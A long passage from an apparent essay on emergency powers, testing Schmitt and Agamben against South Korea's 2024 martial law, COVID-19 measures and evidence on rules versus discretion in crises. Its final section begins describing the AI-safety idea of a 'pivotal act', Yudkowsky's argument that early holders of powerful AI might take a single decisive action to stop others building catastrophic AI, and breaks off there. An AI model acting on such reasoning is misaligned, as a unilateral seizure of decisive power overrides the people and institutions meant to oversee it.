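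The courts have not punished everyone on the losing side, which is evidence that judges do not merely follow whoever holds power. The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026) reports that judges cleared Yoon of lying at the trial of his former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, because suspicion was not enough to prove the charge. A week earlier, the Supreme Court had voted nine to three to overturn Han's own conviction for aiding the plot and send the case back. The party now in government called that ruling a "judicial insurrection", as KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports, and some of its leaders threatened to impeach the chief justice.

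### Who decided on the exception?

Yoon decided that there was an emergency, the Assembly ended it, and the Constitutional Court ruled four months later that there had never been one. Each used a power that the constitution gave it, and the Assembly and the Court overrode Yoon's decision. This is the arrangement of norms of competence that Kelsen had in mind. Schmitt's sovereign also judges whether the danger is real, so it makes little sense to say that he faked one. Korean judges could say this about Yoon because the law gave them a standard that did not depend on his word. In his closing statement on appeal, Yoon called the people "the sovereign" and said that he had wanted to alert them.

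The reasons the arrangement worked are less clear. The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. A few hundred determined troops could probably have emptied the chamber and prevented the Assembly from using its right to end martial law that night. Party politics also mattered, because the opposition had enough seats to pass the resolution alone. A president whose party held the majority might never have faced a vote.

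These facts support Posner and Vermeule, but the law shaped what everyone involved was trying to do. The court found that Yoon told an army commander that the Assembly did not seem to have a quorum yet, and ordered the troops to break down the doors and drag everyone out. He would hardly have cared about a quorum if he had thought the vote was a formality. The rule also gave the crowd something definite to protect and, after the vote, gave the cabinet a clear reason to stop.

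Law may also have contributed to the soldiers' reluctance. In the 1990s Korean courts convicted two former presidents, Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo, over a military coup in 1979 and the violence that followed. Officers in 2024 therefore had reason to fear a trial if Yoon failed, though nobody can say how many were thinking of it.

In the following months the law mattered more. Yoon's term ran until 2027, and most of his party at first refused to impeach him. Hostile voters could have punished the party at the next election, but it took an impeachment procedure and a court to remove him before then.

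South Korea is still an easy case for the legal reply. The country was not in grave danger, so people had little reason to rally behind the president out of fear. The trial judges also found that the plan was not very sophisticated and that there had been efforts to limit the use of live ammunition and force. A better-prepared president in a real war would be much harder to stop.

### The American tariff ruling

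In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the US Supreme Court limited an emergency power but left the declaration of emergency alone. Donald Trump had based tariffs on national emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president "regulate" imports to deal with an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. On 20 February 2026 the justices held, six to three, that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them.

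They did not decide whether a decades-long trade deficit was an emergency, so both declarations remained in force. In practice, the president could still decide whether there was an emergency but lost some of his power to decide what to do about it. Congress can end a national emergency, but the president may veto its resolution, so it needs two-thirds of both houses to override him. In South Korea, a simple majority of the members was enough.

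The administration stopped collecting the tariffs, and on the day of the ruling Trump announced a new one under the Trade Act of 1974. Posner and Vermeule would expect a president to reach for another old statute. But the ruling moved him from a power with no fixed limit to one that caps the tariff at 15 per cent and ends it after 150 days unless Congress extends it.

### Can Schmitt's definition fail?

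If Yoon's soldiers had cleared the Assembly and he had stayed in power, a follower of Schmitt could have called him the sovereign. Since he lost, the follower can instead say that the sovereign was the Assembly, the Constitutional Court, or the soldiers who held back. The definition fits whoever prevails, so no outcome could count against it.

Schmitt's defenders can fairly reply that his definition of sovereignty is not a prediction, so events cannot refute it. But Schmitt also claimed that every state has somebody who makes the final decision, and that legal limits cannot bind that person in an exception. These claims are about the world and could be wrong. The political theorist Jonathan White told Brodocz and colleagues that national and European authorities acted together in Europe's financial crisis, and that it was not always clear who was sovereign, "if anyone".

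The related idea that no law constrains the executive in a crisis is easier to test, and *The Bound Executive* (2021) compares it with how governments responded to the pandemic. A version of Schmitt's claim that could be tested in the same way would have to state four things before a crisis:

1. Who the sovereign is, identified by something other than winning, such as command of the army.
2. How grave the danger must be, by a measure that does not depend on anyone's declaration, such as the number of deaths or the loss of territory.
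3. Which limit will give way. For example, soldiers will go on obeying the president after parliament has voted to end the emergency.
4. How long the sovereign's decision must stand before the prediction counts as correct.

Before December 2024, the obvious candidate for sovereign in South Korea was the president, who commanded the army and could declare martial law. He declared it that month, and it lasted about six hours. A defender of Schmitt could fairly exclude this case under the second condition, which requires a grave danger, because there was none. But the same condition weakens the best evidence for Schmitt. In February 1933, Germany's parliament building had burned and its government was exaggerating the threat of a Communist revolt, but this also fell some way short of a danger to the state's existence. The obvious candidate for sovereign then was Hindenburg, who commanded the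 army and signed the emergency decree, but Hitler ended up with unlimited power.

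## Agamben and COVID-19 as a test of the theory

The COVID-19 pandemic was a real danger, unlike the emergency that Yoon declared in South Korea, and in the spring of 2020 governments across the world confined healthy people to their homes. The pandemic was a chance to test Agamben's claim that the exception has become the normal way of governing. He commented on it from its first weeks in Europe, mostly in short texts on his publisher's website, and some of them contain forecasts specific enough to check.

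### What Agamben wrote, and when

Agamben (2020), in *The Invention of an Epidemic*, called Italy's first measures "frenetic, irrational and entirely unfounded". Citing a National Research Council statement that most infections caused mild or moderate symptoms and that about 4 per cent of patients needed intensive care, he concluded that the disease was not very different from ordinary flu. He argued that terrorism was exhausted as a reason for exceptional measures and that an epidemic offered the ideal new pretext. RealClearBooks' *The Prophet of Covid Tyranny* (2023), a sympathetic account, notes that he published this only five days after the first Italian lockdowns. He also predicted that, because the decree was so vague, the government would soon extend the measures to every region. The government did so within two weeks, though by then the virus had also reached every region.

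He published two more texts in March, which appear with the first in *Three Notes on the Virus (in sequence)*. "Contagion" argues that the decrees treated everyone as a potential infector, just as terrorism laws had treated everyone as a potential terrorist. In "Clarifications" he wrote that Italians would sacrifice work, friendship, religion and politics to avoid falling ill, and that their society "no longer believes in anything but bare life". He worried most about what governments would keep in place afterwards. He also claimed, wrongly, that nobody had ever declared such an emergency because of an epidemic. Milan confined its residents to their homes during the plague of 1576, and in "Contagion" he had quoted a Milanese proclamation from that year.

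By 27 March Agamben was asking in *Reflections on the Plague* why nobody had protested. In May he forecast in *Biosecurity and Politics* that university teaching would stay online from the following year, that the authorities would keep banning crowds, and that devices reading compulsory biometric data would replace face-to-face recognition.

In 2021 Agamben turned to the "green pass", a certificate of vaccination, recovery or a negative test that Italians increasingly needed for public life. Eve (2021) quotes the most notorious passage, from "Second-Class Citizens", where he wrote that the pass turned those without it into bearers of "a virtual yellow star". In a milder statement later that month, reproduced by Latina Press, he and the philosopher Massimo Cacciari wrote that nobody was telling people not to get vaccinated, but that the pass discriminated against people without it and let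 the state track those who had it. In August, according to Feltri (2021), he denied equating the COVID-19 laws with the laws that led to the Holocaust, and said he was comparing how science and politics had affected the law in each case. Aphelis, which keeps a chronology of these texts, lists two appearances before a Senate committee, in October and December.

| Date | Text | Reported COVID-19 deaths in Italy so far | Restrictions |
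|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February 2020 | "The Invention of an Epidemic" | 12 | Eleven towns sealed off |
| 11 March 2020 | "Contagion" | 827 | National lockdown since the day before |
| 17 March 2020 | "Clarifications" | 2,503 | National lockdown |
| 27 March 2020 | "Reflections on the Plague" | 9,134 | Lockdown, with non-essential factories also closed |
| 11 May 2020 | "Biosecurity and Politics" | about 30,700 | Lockdown easing |
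| July 2021 | "Second-Class Citizens" | about 128,000 | Pass about to be required for indoor dining and museums |
| 7 October 2021 | First Senate hearing | about 131,000 | Pass about to be required at work |

### Friends, critics and defenders

The French philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy, an old friend of Agamben's, replied within a day. In *Viral Exception*, Nancy (2020) put the new virus's death rate at about thirty times that of flu, for which there was a vaccine. He thought a world closely connected by travel and technology was producing the exception by itself, and that blaming governments was a diversion. He added that Agamben had once advised him to refuse a heart transplant, without which he would probably have died.

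Roberto Esposito, an Italian philosopher who shares Agamben's interest in how politics controls biological life, replied the next day. In his reply, which a reader posted under positions politics' *Jean-Luc Nancy responds to Giorgio Agamben about the Coronavirus*, he grants that constant government by urgent decree can shift power to the executive in the long run. But he does not put special prisons and a two-week quarantine in the same category. He saw the interference between Italy's national and regional authorities as a sign of public power breaking down rather than of a totalitarian takeover.

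Later critics challenged the philosophy itself. In *Agamben WTF, or How Philosophy Failed the Pandemic*, Bratton (2021) argues that Agamben's position was already present in his theory, which treats almost any public intervention in biology as domination. Bratton uses the example of masks to show that the theory overlooks how people can infect a stranger they pass, whatever their intentions. Adam Kotsko, who has translated many of Agamben's books, wrote with more regret. In Slate's *Giorgio Agamben's COVID denial* (2022), he recalls persuading Agamben to let him cut a comparison with Eichmann from one English version. He argues that Agamben's distrust of the state blinded him to the people whom governments exposed to the virus by leaving them "free" to go to work.

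Agamben's defenders say that his critics misread him. According to Ill Will, he never firmly denied that the virus existed, and wanted to point out contradictions in the official account. This is truer of his later texts than of the first, in which he wrote of an "alleged epidemic". Donatella Di Cesare, an Italian philosopher, complained in an open letter published by IHU (2021) that he never admitted this mistake. Colebrook (2023), in *Deconstructing COVID Time*, uses his work to argue that the real problem was an uncritical attachment to expertise. ArtReview objects that Bratton never answers Agamben's question about what a society values besides survival.

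The best defence of Agamben sets the epidemiology aside. It asks what happens to a state's power to confine healthy people once the state has used it, a question that doesn't depend on the virus's death rate. Although critical of Agamben, *Must Society be Defended from Agamben?* (Critical Legal Thinking, 2020) calls this his strongest argument. Six years later, much of the answer is also known.

### Was the danger a pretext?

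Agamben's own source should have alarmed him. Italy had about 60 million people and a little over 5,000 intensive care beds. If 1 per cent of the population had fallen ill at about the same time, and 4 per cent of those patients had needed intensive care, hospitals would have needed 24,000 beds. A month after his first text, the civil protection agency reported 662 deaths in a single day, and Italy's official death toll eventually passed 190,000.

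Governments could still have exploited a real danger. But if they had mainly wanted a pretext, the leaders most impatient with legal limits should have been the keenest on lockdowns, and some were not. Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, played the virus down and fought the state governors who imposed restrictions. Lundgren, Klamberg and colleagues (2020) found in *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* that 79 of 180 states had not declared a state of emergency by 12 June 2020. As they point out, human rights law lets states restrict movement and assembly quite severely without declaring one.

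One of their findings does support Agamben's case. Nearly all the declarations came within about a month, although the virus had hit some of these countries far harder than others. States also tended to follow their neighbours, so governments seem to have responded to one another's alarm as well as to the disease. This is some evidence of panic, but it is not evidence that anyone invented the epidemic.

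### Were parliaments and courts sidelined?

Tom Ginsburg of the University of Chicago and Mila Versteeg of the University of Virginia tested the "Schmittian" view that nobody can effectively check the executive in a crisis. For *The Bound Executive* they surveyed more than a hundred countries during the first months of the pandemic. They found that courts, legislatures and regional governments played important roles in constraining national executives. Courts made governments follow the procedure for declaring an emergency, examined whether restrictions on rights were justified, and sometimes ordered governments to do more against the virus. Many legislatures supervised the response and passed new statutes for it.

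In Malawi, for example, a court halted a national lockdown in April 2020 after campaigners objected that the government had made no provision for the poor. *Emergency Powers and State Legislative Capacity During the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes how the highest courts of Michigan and Wisconsin struck down emergency orders, using reasoning similar to what courts use when a legislature has delegated too much of its power.

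The survey is good evidence that checks operated, but weaker evidence that they were strict, because a court that hears a challenge may defer. In Ireland, two former journalists argued that the lockdown legislation, not the virus, was the real exception, and the High Court refused to let their case proceed. MagShamhráin (2022), in *The State of Exception between Schmitt and Agamben*, notes how close their argument is to Agamben's, though they may never have read him.

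Italy fits Agamben's prediction better than most democracies. The cabinet declared the emergency on 31 January 2020 under the Civil Protection Code, as Questione Giustizia records. It then governed largely through decree-laws, which lapse after sixty days unless parliament confirms them, and through orders of the prime minister, on which parliament did not vote. The code limited an emergency to two years, and as that limit approached, the government used another decree-law to add two months.

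Parliament had some say in the emergency. The lower house amended the decree of July 2021 that prolonged it to the end of that year (Astrid, 2021). But Agamben was partly right when he told the Senate committee in October that the legislature had been reduced to approving whatever the executive did. He was speaking about a bill to extend the green pass, and the government made its version of the main article a matter of confidence (Senato della Repubblica, 2021, record for 10 November), so senators could not reject it without bringing down the cabinet. Italian governments had made a bad habit of using this device years before the pandemic.

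He was less fair to lawyers. Agamben (2020) complained in "A Question", published in April 2020, that jurists were silent about the constitution. Some did speak up, though late. Calamo Specchia (2021), a professor of constitutional law, put her doubts about the pass to the same Senate committee the day before he appeared. The Constitutional Court also examined the system that year and held that the main decree-law had not handed legislative power to the prime minister.

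### Which measures outlasted the disease?

Italian universities did teach largely online for another year, but then students returned to lecture halls and crowds to football grounds. Italy ended its emergency on 31 March 2022 and dropped most uses of the green pass over the following months. France's special health-emergency regime ended that summer, and most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act had already lapsed. Other powers remain in ordinary law. English ministers had imposed their lockdowns mainly under a public health act of 1984, which is still in force.

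All fifty American governors used emergency powers during the pandemic. Afterwards, many state legislatures took away powers that governors had accumulated over generations, which is the opposite of what Agamben expected. In *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, Schwab (2026) thinks these cuts were a shortsighted overcorrection.

Surveillance provides better examples for Agamben. In March 2020, Critical Legal Thinking pointed to China's health code app, which assigned each person a colour. In 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned some bank customers' codes red to stop them protesting about their frozen savings. The authorities punished the officials, and China abandoned most of the system when it ended its zero-COVID policy that winter.

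The best case for Agamben's view is Hungary. On 30 March 2020 its parliament, in which Viktor Orbán's coalition held two-thirds of the seats, let the government rule by decree with no end date. The same act suspended by-elections and referendums and made it a crime to spread falsehoods that hindered the response. Parliament ended that emergency in June, but the government declared another in November. In May 2022, as the epidemic receded, Orbán declared a third because of the war in Ukraine. His government was still renewing it in 2025, and had also used decrees for ordinary business such as taxing company profits. As Agamben said would happen, the government kept its emergency powers after the danger that first justified them had been replaced by another.

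Hungary can be compared with other countries using data from the V-Dem project at the University of Gothenburg, which tracked seven kinds of violation of democratic standards in 144 countries. These included discrimination, abusive enforcement, measures without a time limit, and restrictions on legislatures or the media. For 2020, V-Dem recorded major violations in 9 democracies, moderate violations in 23, and major or moderate violations in 55 autocracies. Restrictions on the media were the most common kind. V-Dem judged that the pandemic's direct effect on levels of liberal democracy that year was limited, but warned that the longer-term effects could be worse.

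Hungary was not alone, but most democracies did not behave like it. V-Dem had stopped classing Hungary as a democracy by the time the pandemic began. Hungary's case shows what a government that has already weakened the checks on its power can do with an emergency, but it is poor evidence that an epidemic can make a healthy democracy stop being one.

### Did people give up everything else to survive?

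Agamben's claim that people believe in nothing but their own survival is the hardest of his claims to measure. The Hedgehog Review (2020), otherwise critical, conceded that the very high approval of restrictions in Germany supported his claim about public acceptance. But approval does not show what people were trying to protect. The Italian psychoanalyst Sergio Benvenuto wrote in March 2020 that a young friend who kept three metres away from him did so mostly to protect him, because he was old. A student who stays at home for his grandmother's sake also gives up a great deal, but hardly because he cares only about his own survival.

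The acceptance did not last either. In June 2020 large crowds in many countries marched against police violence despite the risk of infection. Opponents of the green pass later organised across Italy, including student groups that invited Agamben to speak. Governments also kept meatpackers, couriers and nurses at work throughout, so they were weighing survival against other things, less carefully for some people than for others.

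### What the pandemic could and could not test

The pandemic most directly tests Agamben's claim that emergency techniques pass into ordinary law. The evidence is mixed but leans against him, since the harshest measures ended in most democracies. The pandemic is only a weak test of his claim that governments resort to emergency measures more and more often. Governments issued about a hundred emergency declarations in response to it, but a disease on this scale is rare, so these are weak evidence for or against a trend.

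The pandemic could not test Agamben's deepest claim, that all Western law has rested on the exception from the start, because no outcome could refute it. If Italy had kept the green pass for good, he could have cited it as proof. Since Italy dropped it, he can say that the state can still bring it back, which is true of any state that can pass a public health law.

Agamben's appeal to the Senate fits that claim badly. Kotsko was surprised to hear him ask legislators to assert themselves against the executive, because *Homo Sacer* and *State of Exception* had argued that a return to normal legal structures was no solution. The request makes sense only if a parliament can sometimes restrain a government, as his liberal critics had argued.

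## Do rules made in advance help or hinder decisions in a crisis?

Parliaments and courts can sometimes restrain a government in an emergency, but that doesn't mean they should. If a rule keeps a government from doing the one thing that would have helped, citizens may wish the government had broken it. The dispute between Schmitt and his legal critics therefore depends partly on the practical question of whether people decide better in a crisis when they have to follow rules written in calmer times.

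### The case for discretion

People write rules with past crises in mind, so the rules may not fit a new one. The drafters in the payment failure described earlier had not thought of a power to postpone debts. The American political theorist Stephen Holmes (2009) sets out a real example of this argument in *In Case of Emergency* before rejecting it. Criminal law is written for offenders whom the police can deal with at home, and the law of war for enemies that can surrender, sign a treaty or be deterred by threats. After September 2001, defenders of presidential power argued that a scattered terrorist group that might obtain a nuclear weapon fitted neither body of law.

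Following rules also takes time, because somebody has to get a warrant or hold a vote. Posner and Vermeule, whom Holmes quotes, warn that when time is short "procedural excess can be disastrous".

An opponent who knows the rules can plan around them. If the police must charge or release a suspect within seven days, a terrorist group can train its members to stay silent for eight. Governments can also exploit rules. A government that may use soldiers only against an insurrection has a reason to call a strike an insurrection.

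### The case for rules

Holmes begins his reply with something he saw in a hospital, where his daughter lay in a coma after a fall. Two nurses hurried in to give her a transfusion. One read the blood type aloud from the bag and the other read it from the chart, then they swapped and repeated the check. They knew delay was dangerous, but they took the extra seconds because the wrong blood can kill, and people under pressure make mistakes they would easily avoid at other times.

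In an emergency room, urgency is the main reason for rules, although it is usually given as an argument for discretion. Nurses who have no time to think can follow a procedure that somebody worked out beforehand. A team can also rehearse a rule, which it can't do with discretion. Holmes thinks rules make improvisation easier, because nurses who don't have to wonder whether to wash their hands can attend to whatever is unusual about the patient.

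A defender of discretion can answer that nurses see the same problems repeatedly, while nuclear terrorism would be new. Holmes accepts this but points out that the people who respond to a new threat have the same weaknesses as ever. They freeze, fixate on one danger while missing another, and hate to admit mistakes. Rules can guard against these failings even when nobody has seen the threat before.

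Holmes also thinks that defenders of discretion confuse urgent threats with new ones. A house fire is urgent but familiar, so firefighters can drill for it. Nuclear terrorism is new but will last for decades, so officials have time to consult and revise their plans. Holmes recommends rules about what to do in response to urgent threats, and rules about how to make decisions about lasting ones, like the medical rule of getting a second opinion before major surgery. A legislature may not be able to say in advance when the government may hold someone without charge, but it can say what procedure the government must follow. The hardest case is a threat that is both urgent and new, because nobody has drilled for it and there is little time to consult.

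Holmes acknowledges that a badly designed rule can block a good one. His example is a five-step checklist that reduced bloodstream infections in Michigan's intensive care units by two-thirds within three months. An office that protects research subjects then prohibited the checklist because patients and staff had not given informed consent.

The literary scholar Elaine Scarry, in *To paraphrase Dr Johnson*, calls thinking and emergency action "deeply compatible". According to the Hannah Arendt Center's *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), which discusses her book of that name, Scarry objects to governments' unspoken assumption that people can either think or act, but not both. She argues that people do think in emergencies, but nobody recognises much of this thinking because it takes the form of habit. Someone who has practised resuscitation in a class, for instance, already knows where to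 put their hands when a stranger collapses. The Christian Century describes one of her main examples, Switzerland, which spent sixty years building fallout shelters for all its inhabitants and shared rehearsed tasks among the population.

This is a good answer to the claim that an emergency leaves no time for thought. But a habit works by narrowing the options a person considers, which is harmful if the right option is not among them.

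The legal scholar Paul Kahn (2015), in *Philosophy and the Politics of Unreason*, makes a more Schmittian objection to Holmes. Holmes assumes that a state at war is trying to keep people safe but doing it badly. Kahn argues that once a state takes up killing and being killed, "reason is not much of a guide to action", and actions that seem counterproductive may have meaning as sacrifice. Kahn's argument may explain why governments at war ignore sensible advice, but it doesn't show that the advice is wrong. Citizens who care more about surviving than about the meaning of sacrifice still have reason to want good rules.

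### Ulysses and his crew

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example of precommitment, or binding oneself to a rule in advance to avoid deciding differently under pressure. In Homer, the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear it and survive, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. The rowers have wax in their ears so that they can't hear the song.

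*Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster 2003) describes the usual view that people make precommitments when calm to prevent rash decisions later. Spinoza applied this idea to government in the seventeenth century, observing that kings instruct their judges to disregard any illegal order from the king himself. An emergency clause might bind a whole country in the same way. After a terrorist attack, frightened citizens demand that politicians do something, and the politicians want to oblige them. Limits adopted beforehand could keep both from overreacting.

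Elster later came to doubt that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with changing his mind by telling him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thinks this is too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He points out that Ulysses constrained his crew as well as himself, by putting wax in the rowers' ears.

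The National Emergencies Act of 1976 supports Seip, since Congress used it to bind presidents. This weakens the metaphor of self-binding more than the case for emergency rules, because a legislature that distrusts future presidents has good reason to bind them. The bigger problem is that those who write the rules may be protecting their own power, so a rule made in advance is not necessarily wise. Legislators also do not always write emergency rules calmly. The Patriot Act, for example, became law 45 days after the attacks of September 2001.

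In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. This is easy in the story because Circe has told Ulysses exactly what the Sirens will do, but drafters of constitutions have no such warning. A president who wants to break a rule in a crisis may be panicking or power-hungry, but may also know something the drafters did not. Trusting the earlier decision makes sense only if there is reason to expect the later one to be worse.

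### Comparing the expected losses

Suppose a government can either follow an existing rule or improvise. Let *p* be the chance that the rule does not fit the crisis, and *M* the loss if it doesn't. Let *q* be the chance that an improvised decision is a bad one, *B* the loss if it is, and *D* the cost of the time spent working out what to do. The rule is the better choice when:

*p* × *M* < *q* × *B* + *D*

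In an example with invented numbers, following a rule that doesn't fit the crisis does 50 units of harm. An improvised decision is bad 30 per cent of the time and then does 40 units of harm, and the time spent working it out always adds another 3. Improvising therefore does 0.3 × 40 + 3 = 15 units of harm on average. In a familiar crisis, where the rule has a 12 per cent chance of not fitting, following it does an average of 0.12 × 50 = 6 units, so the government should follow it. In a new kind of crisis, where that chance is 60 per cent, following the rule does an average of 30 units, so the government should improvise. Improvising is better whenever the chance that the rule doesn't fit is above 30 per cent.

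Delay can also reverse the result. If following the rule means waiting for a vote, and the wait adds a loss of 10, the total loss under the rule is 16 even in the familiar crisis, slightly more than the loss from improvising.

A government could combine rules with improvisation by following the rule unless a second, independent official agrees that it doesn't fit. Suppose this official recognises two-thirds of the cases the rule doesn't fit and never abandons a rule that does fit. Suppose also that getting the official's agreement raises the loss from improvising by 5, to 20.

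| Average loss (invented numbers) | Familiar crisis | New kind of crisis | If both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the rule | 6 | 30 | 18 |
| Always improvise | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Follow the rule unless a second official agrees that it doesn't fit | 3.6 | 18 | 10.8 |

The combination is the best choice when nobody can predict which kind of crisis will come, but not when everyone knows the crisis is new.

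The calculation so far assumes that the person improvising is trying to reduce the harm. A president who would gain from a bad decision, such as postponing an election, is more likely to make one. If *q*, the chance of a bad decision, rises from 30 to 80 per cent, the expected harm from improvising is 0.8 × 40 + 3 = 35, and even a rule that probably doesn't fit becomes the better choice. Defenders of discretion usually argue about *p*, the chance that the rule won't fit, while its critics worry more about *q*.

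### Checklists in the operating room

The best experimental evidence for rules in a crisis comes from a simulation trial published in 2013. Seventeen operating-room teams from three institutions went through 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Each team had crisis checklists for a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the rest. Teams missed 23 per cent of the critical steps when they worked from memory and 6 per cent when they had the checklists, and every team did better with them. Ninety-seven per cent of the participants said they would want the checklist used if they were the patient.

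*Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* describes two more simulation studies with similar results. In one, teams in a simulated intensive care unit completed nine key items with a checklist and seven without one. In the other, a written aid reduced the share of omitted steps from 33 to 10 per cent.

These are large effects, but the researchers counted steps, not lives saved. They also studied emergencies for which doctors already know the right steps, so the rule was very likely to fit. The trials show that stress makes trained people forget what they know. Stress probably does the same to cabinets, but they are often unsure what the right steps are.

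Routine checklists have a more mixed record. A 2009 study of a World Health Organization checklist for ordinary operations found that deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and hospitals around the world adopted the checklist. The Canadian province of Ontario later made hospitals report publicly on their use of such checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals before and after they introduced checklists. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could have been due to chance, and complications hardly changed.

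This doesn't contradict the simulation trial, because the two kinds of list serve different purposes. *Augmented Reality in Enhancing Operating Room Crisis Checklist Adherence* explains that staff use a pre-surgery list to confirm the patient's identity and the plan, and a crisis list to respond once something has gone wrong. The results also don't prove that the routine lists are useless. They are compatible with a modest benefit, and other studies have found a substantial one.

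The most likely explanation is that many staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations, but the province had not required any team training. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports doubts about such figures that the Harvard physician Lucian Leape raised in an editorial on the study. Urbach and colleagues also cite a Dutch hospital where, after the checklist became compulsory, staff fully completed it for only 39 per cent of operations. Deaths fell only among patients whose checklists were fully completed, although staff may have been more likely to finish them in easier cases.

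The Ontario result applies to politics better than the simulation trial does. A surgeon can tick a box without doing the check, and a president can treat a duty to consult the cabinet as a formality, as several of Yoon's ministers said he did before declaring martial law. Unlike a surgeon, who gains nothing from skipping the check, a president may also gain a great deal from evading the duty.

### The Mann Gulch fire

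On 5 August 1949, fifteen smokejumpers parachuted in to fight a small fire in Mann Gulch, Montana, and joined a ranger who had been fighting it alone. Within two hours the fire overran them, and thirteen of the sixteen men died. In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, the organisational theorist Karl Weick (1993) analysed the disaster using a book by Norman Maclean.

The men expected what they called a 10:00 fire, one they could surround by ten the next morning, and they kept believing this as the evidence against it grew. Then the foreman, Wagner Dodge, saw that the fire had crossed the gulch and was 200 yards ahead of them. He turned the crew uphill, but the flames were gaining on them. He shouted to them to drop their tools. Then he lit a second fire in the grass in front of them and told them to lie down in its ashes, where the main fire would have nothing to burn. Nobody obeyed.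 Dodge lay down in the ashes and lived, and two of the men who ran reached safety through a gap in the ridge.

Weick argues that the crew broke down as an organisation before the fire reached it. The men hardly knew Dodge or one another, they could barely hear or see, and his orders made no sense to them. Weick thinks that without their tools they stopped seeing themselves as a crew under a foreman. A blog post, *Hang on to your tools* (2009), objects that in Maclean's account most of the men dropped their tools and still had no chance of outrunning the fire. This is a good reason not to emphasise the tools, but it doesn't affect Weick's point about the escape fire, which could have saved everyone.

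Both sides can use the case. Dodge survived by improvising, while the others ran, which is the most deeply learned response to danger. Scarry's rehearsed habits help only if people have rehearsed the right ones. But Dodge's invention had some basis in existing rules. *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* lists the Forest Service's four guidelines for fire emergencies, which included starting a backfire and not letting the fire pick the spot where it hits you. Weick thinks the escape fire fits all four, "if we stretch a bit". The tactic later became part of firefighters' standard knowledge, so later crews would not have to invent it.

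The case also bears on Schmitt, because Dodge was in charge, recognised that the normal plan no longer applied, and made the right decision without hesitation. His escape fire saved only him because the others didn't understand it. Had they practised it beforehand, they would probably have obeyed. This is a single disaster, which Maclean reconstructed decades later, so it cannot show how often this happens. Dodge also had nothing to gain from misleading his crew, whereas a president might, so people have more reason to hesitate when a president gives a strange order.

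### Emergency powers and deaths in natural disasters

In *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) found that the more advantages a constitution gave the executive in an emergency, the more people died in a disaster of a given severity. If extra powers help governments save lives, the benefit ought to be visible after earthquakes and floods, because speed matters and there is little dispute about the goal.

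An earlier version of their analysis covers up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011 and controls for severity using the number of people affected. It measures the advantages by using the half of their index that covers what a government may do during an emergency. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the result. The difficulty of declaring an emergency, including whether someone else had to approve it, was not significantly related to deaths overall. But in sudden disasters such as earthquakes and floods, more people died where an emergency was easy to declare.

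Their explanation is that governments use the powers for other purposes. The dictator Rafael Trujillo, for example, used a hurricane in the Dominican Republic to declare martial law, impose emergency taxes and entrench his rule.

But one of the study's findings makes it hard to conclude that the powers cause deaths. The results were much the same whether or not a government had declared an emergency. If using the powers killed people, the effect should be stronger where a government had activated them. Countries that write such powers into their constitutions may be worse at disaster relief for reasons the analysis misses. The study is better evidence that broad powers don't save lives than that they cause deaths.

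Disasters are also a fairly mild test of a government's honesty, since Bjørnskov and colleagues found that political turmoil leads to unlawful emergencies more often than disasters do. A war might require secrecy or force that no flood does, and the disaster figures don't cover that.

### Means, deciders and deadlines

Rules about means, which specify what officials may do, are the kind most likely to fit an unforeseen crisis badly. For familiar emergencies such as floods and epidemics, legislators can write detailed rules of this kind and officials can practise them. For unfamiliar emergencies, a broad power with a few outright prohibitions is safer than a list of permitted measures.

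Rules about who decides, the norms of competence on which the legal reply to Schmitt rests, hold up better when something unexpected happens. Their main drawback is delay, which drafters can reduce by letting the executive act first and seek approval afterwards. The disaster study shows no sign that making a declaration harder leads to more deaths. But approval works only if the person giving it is willing to object. Before the Tenerife air disaster, which *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* discusses, a captain began his takeoff without clearance. His copilot suspected that another plane was on the runway but did not say so.

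Rules about when emergency powers end require even less foresight. If the danger outlasts the deadline, an honest government has to ask for an extension, which takes some time and perhaps an awkward debate. A government that declared a false emergency may lose most of what it hoped to gain. Deadlines therefore matter more in politics than in hospitals, where nobody benefits from prolonging an emergency such as a cardiac arrest.

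Renewal can become routine, as it has for the American emergency declared in September 2001. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed requiring a larger parliamentary majority the longer an emergency lasts. This would make it harder for a government to prolong an emergency with only its own supporters' votes, but it would also let a minority end emergency powers while the danger was still real.

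## AI developers and pivotal acts as private decisions on the exception

Deadlines and approval rules can restrain presidents because presidents hold their power under a constitution. Some writers on AI safety have asked whether a private company, with no such authority, might one day have to decide that the world is in mortal danger and act on that judgment. They use the term "pivotal act" for a single decisive action, usually taken with the help of powerful AI, that stops anyone from building a catastrophic AI.

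### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for a pivotal act in a September 2021 online conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He expected developers to become able to scale artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general abilities like a human's, up to dangerously superhuman levels. In the best case, he thought, only a few actors would have AGI for the first three months to two years, and they could choose not to scale it up. After that, too many others would have the code, and one of them would destroy the world.

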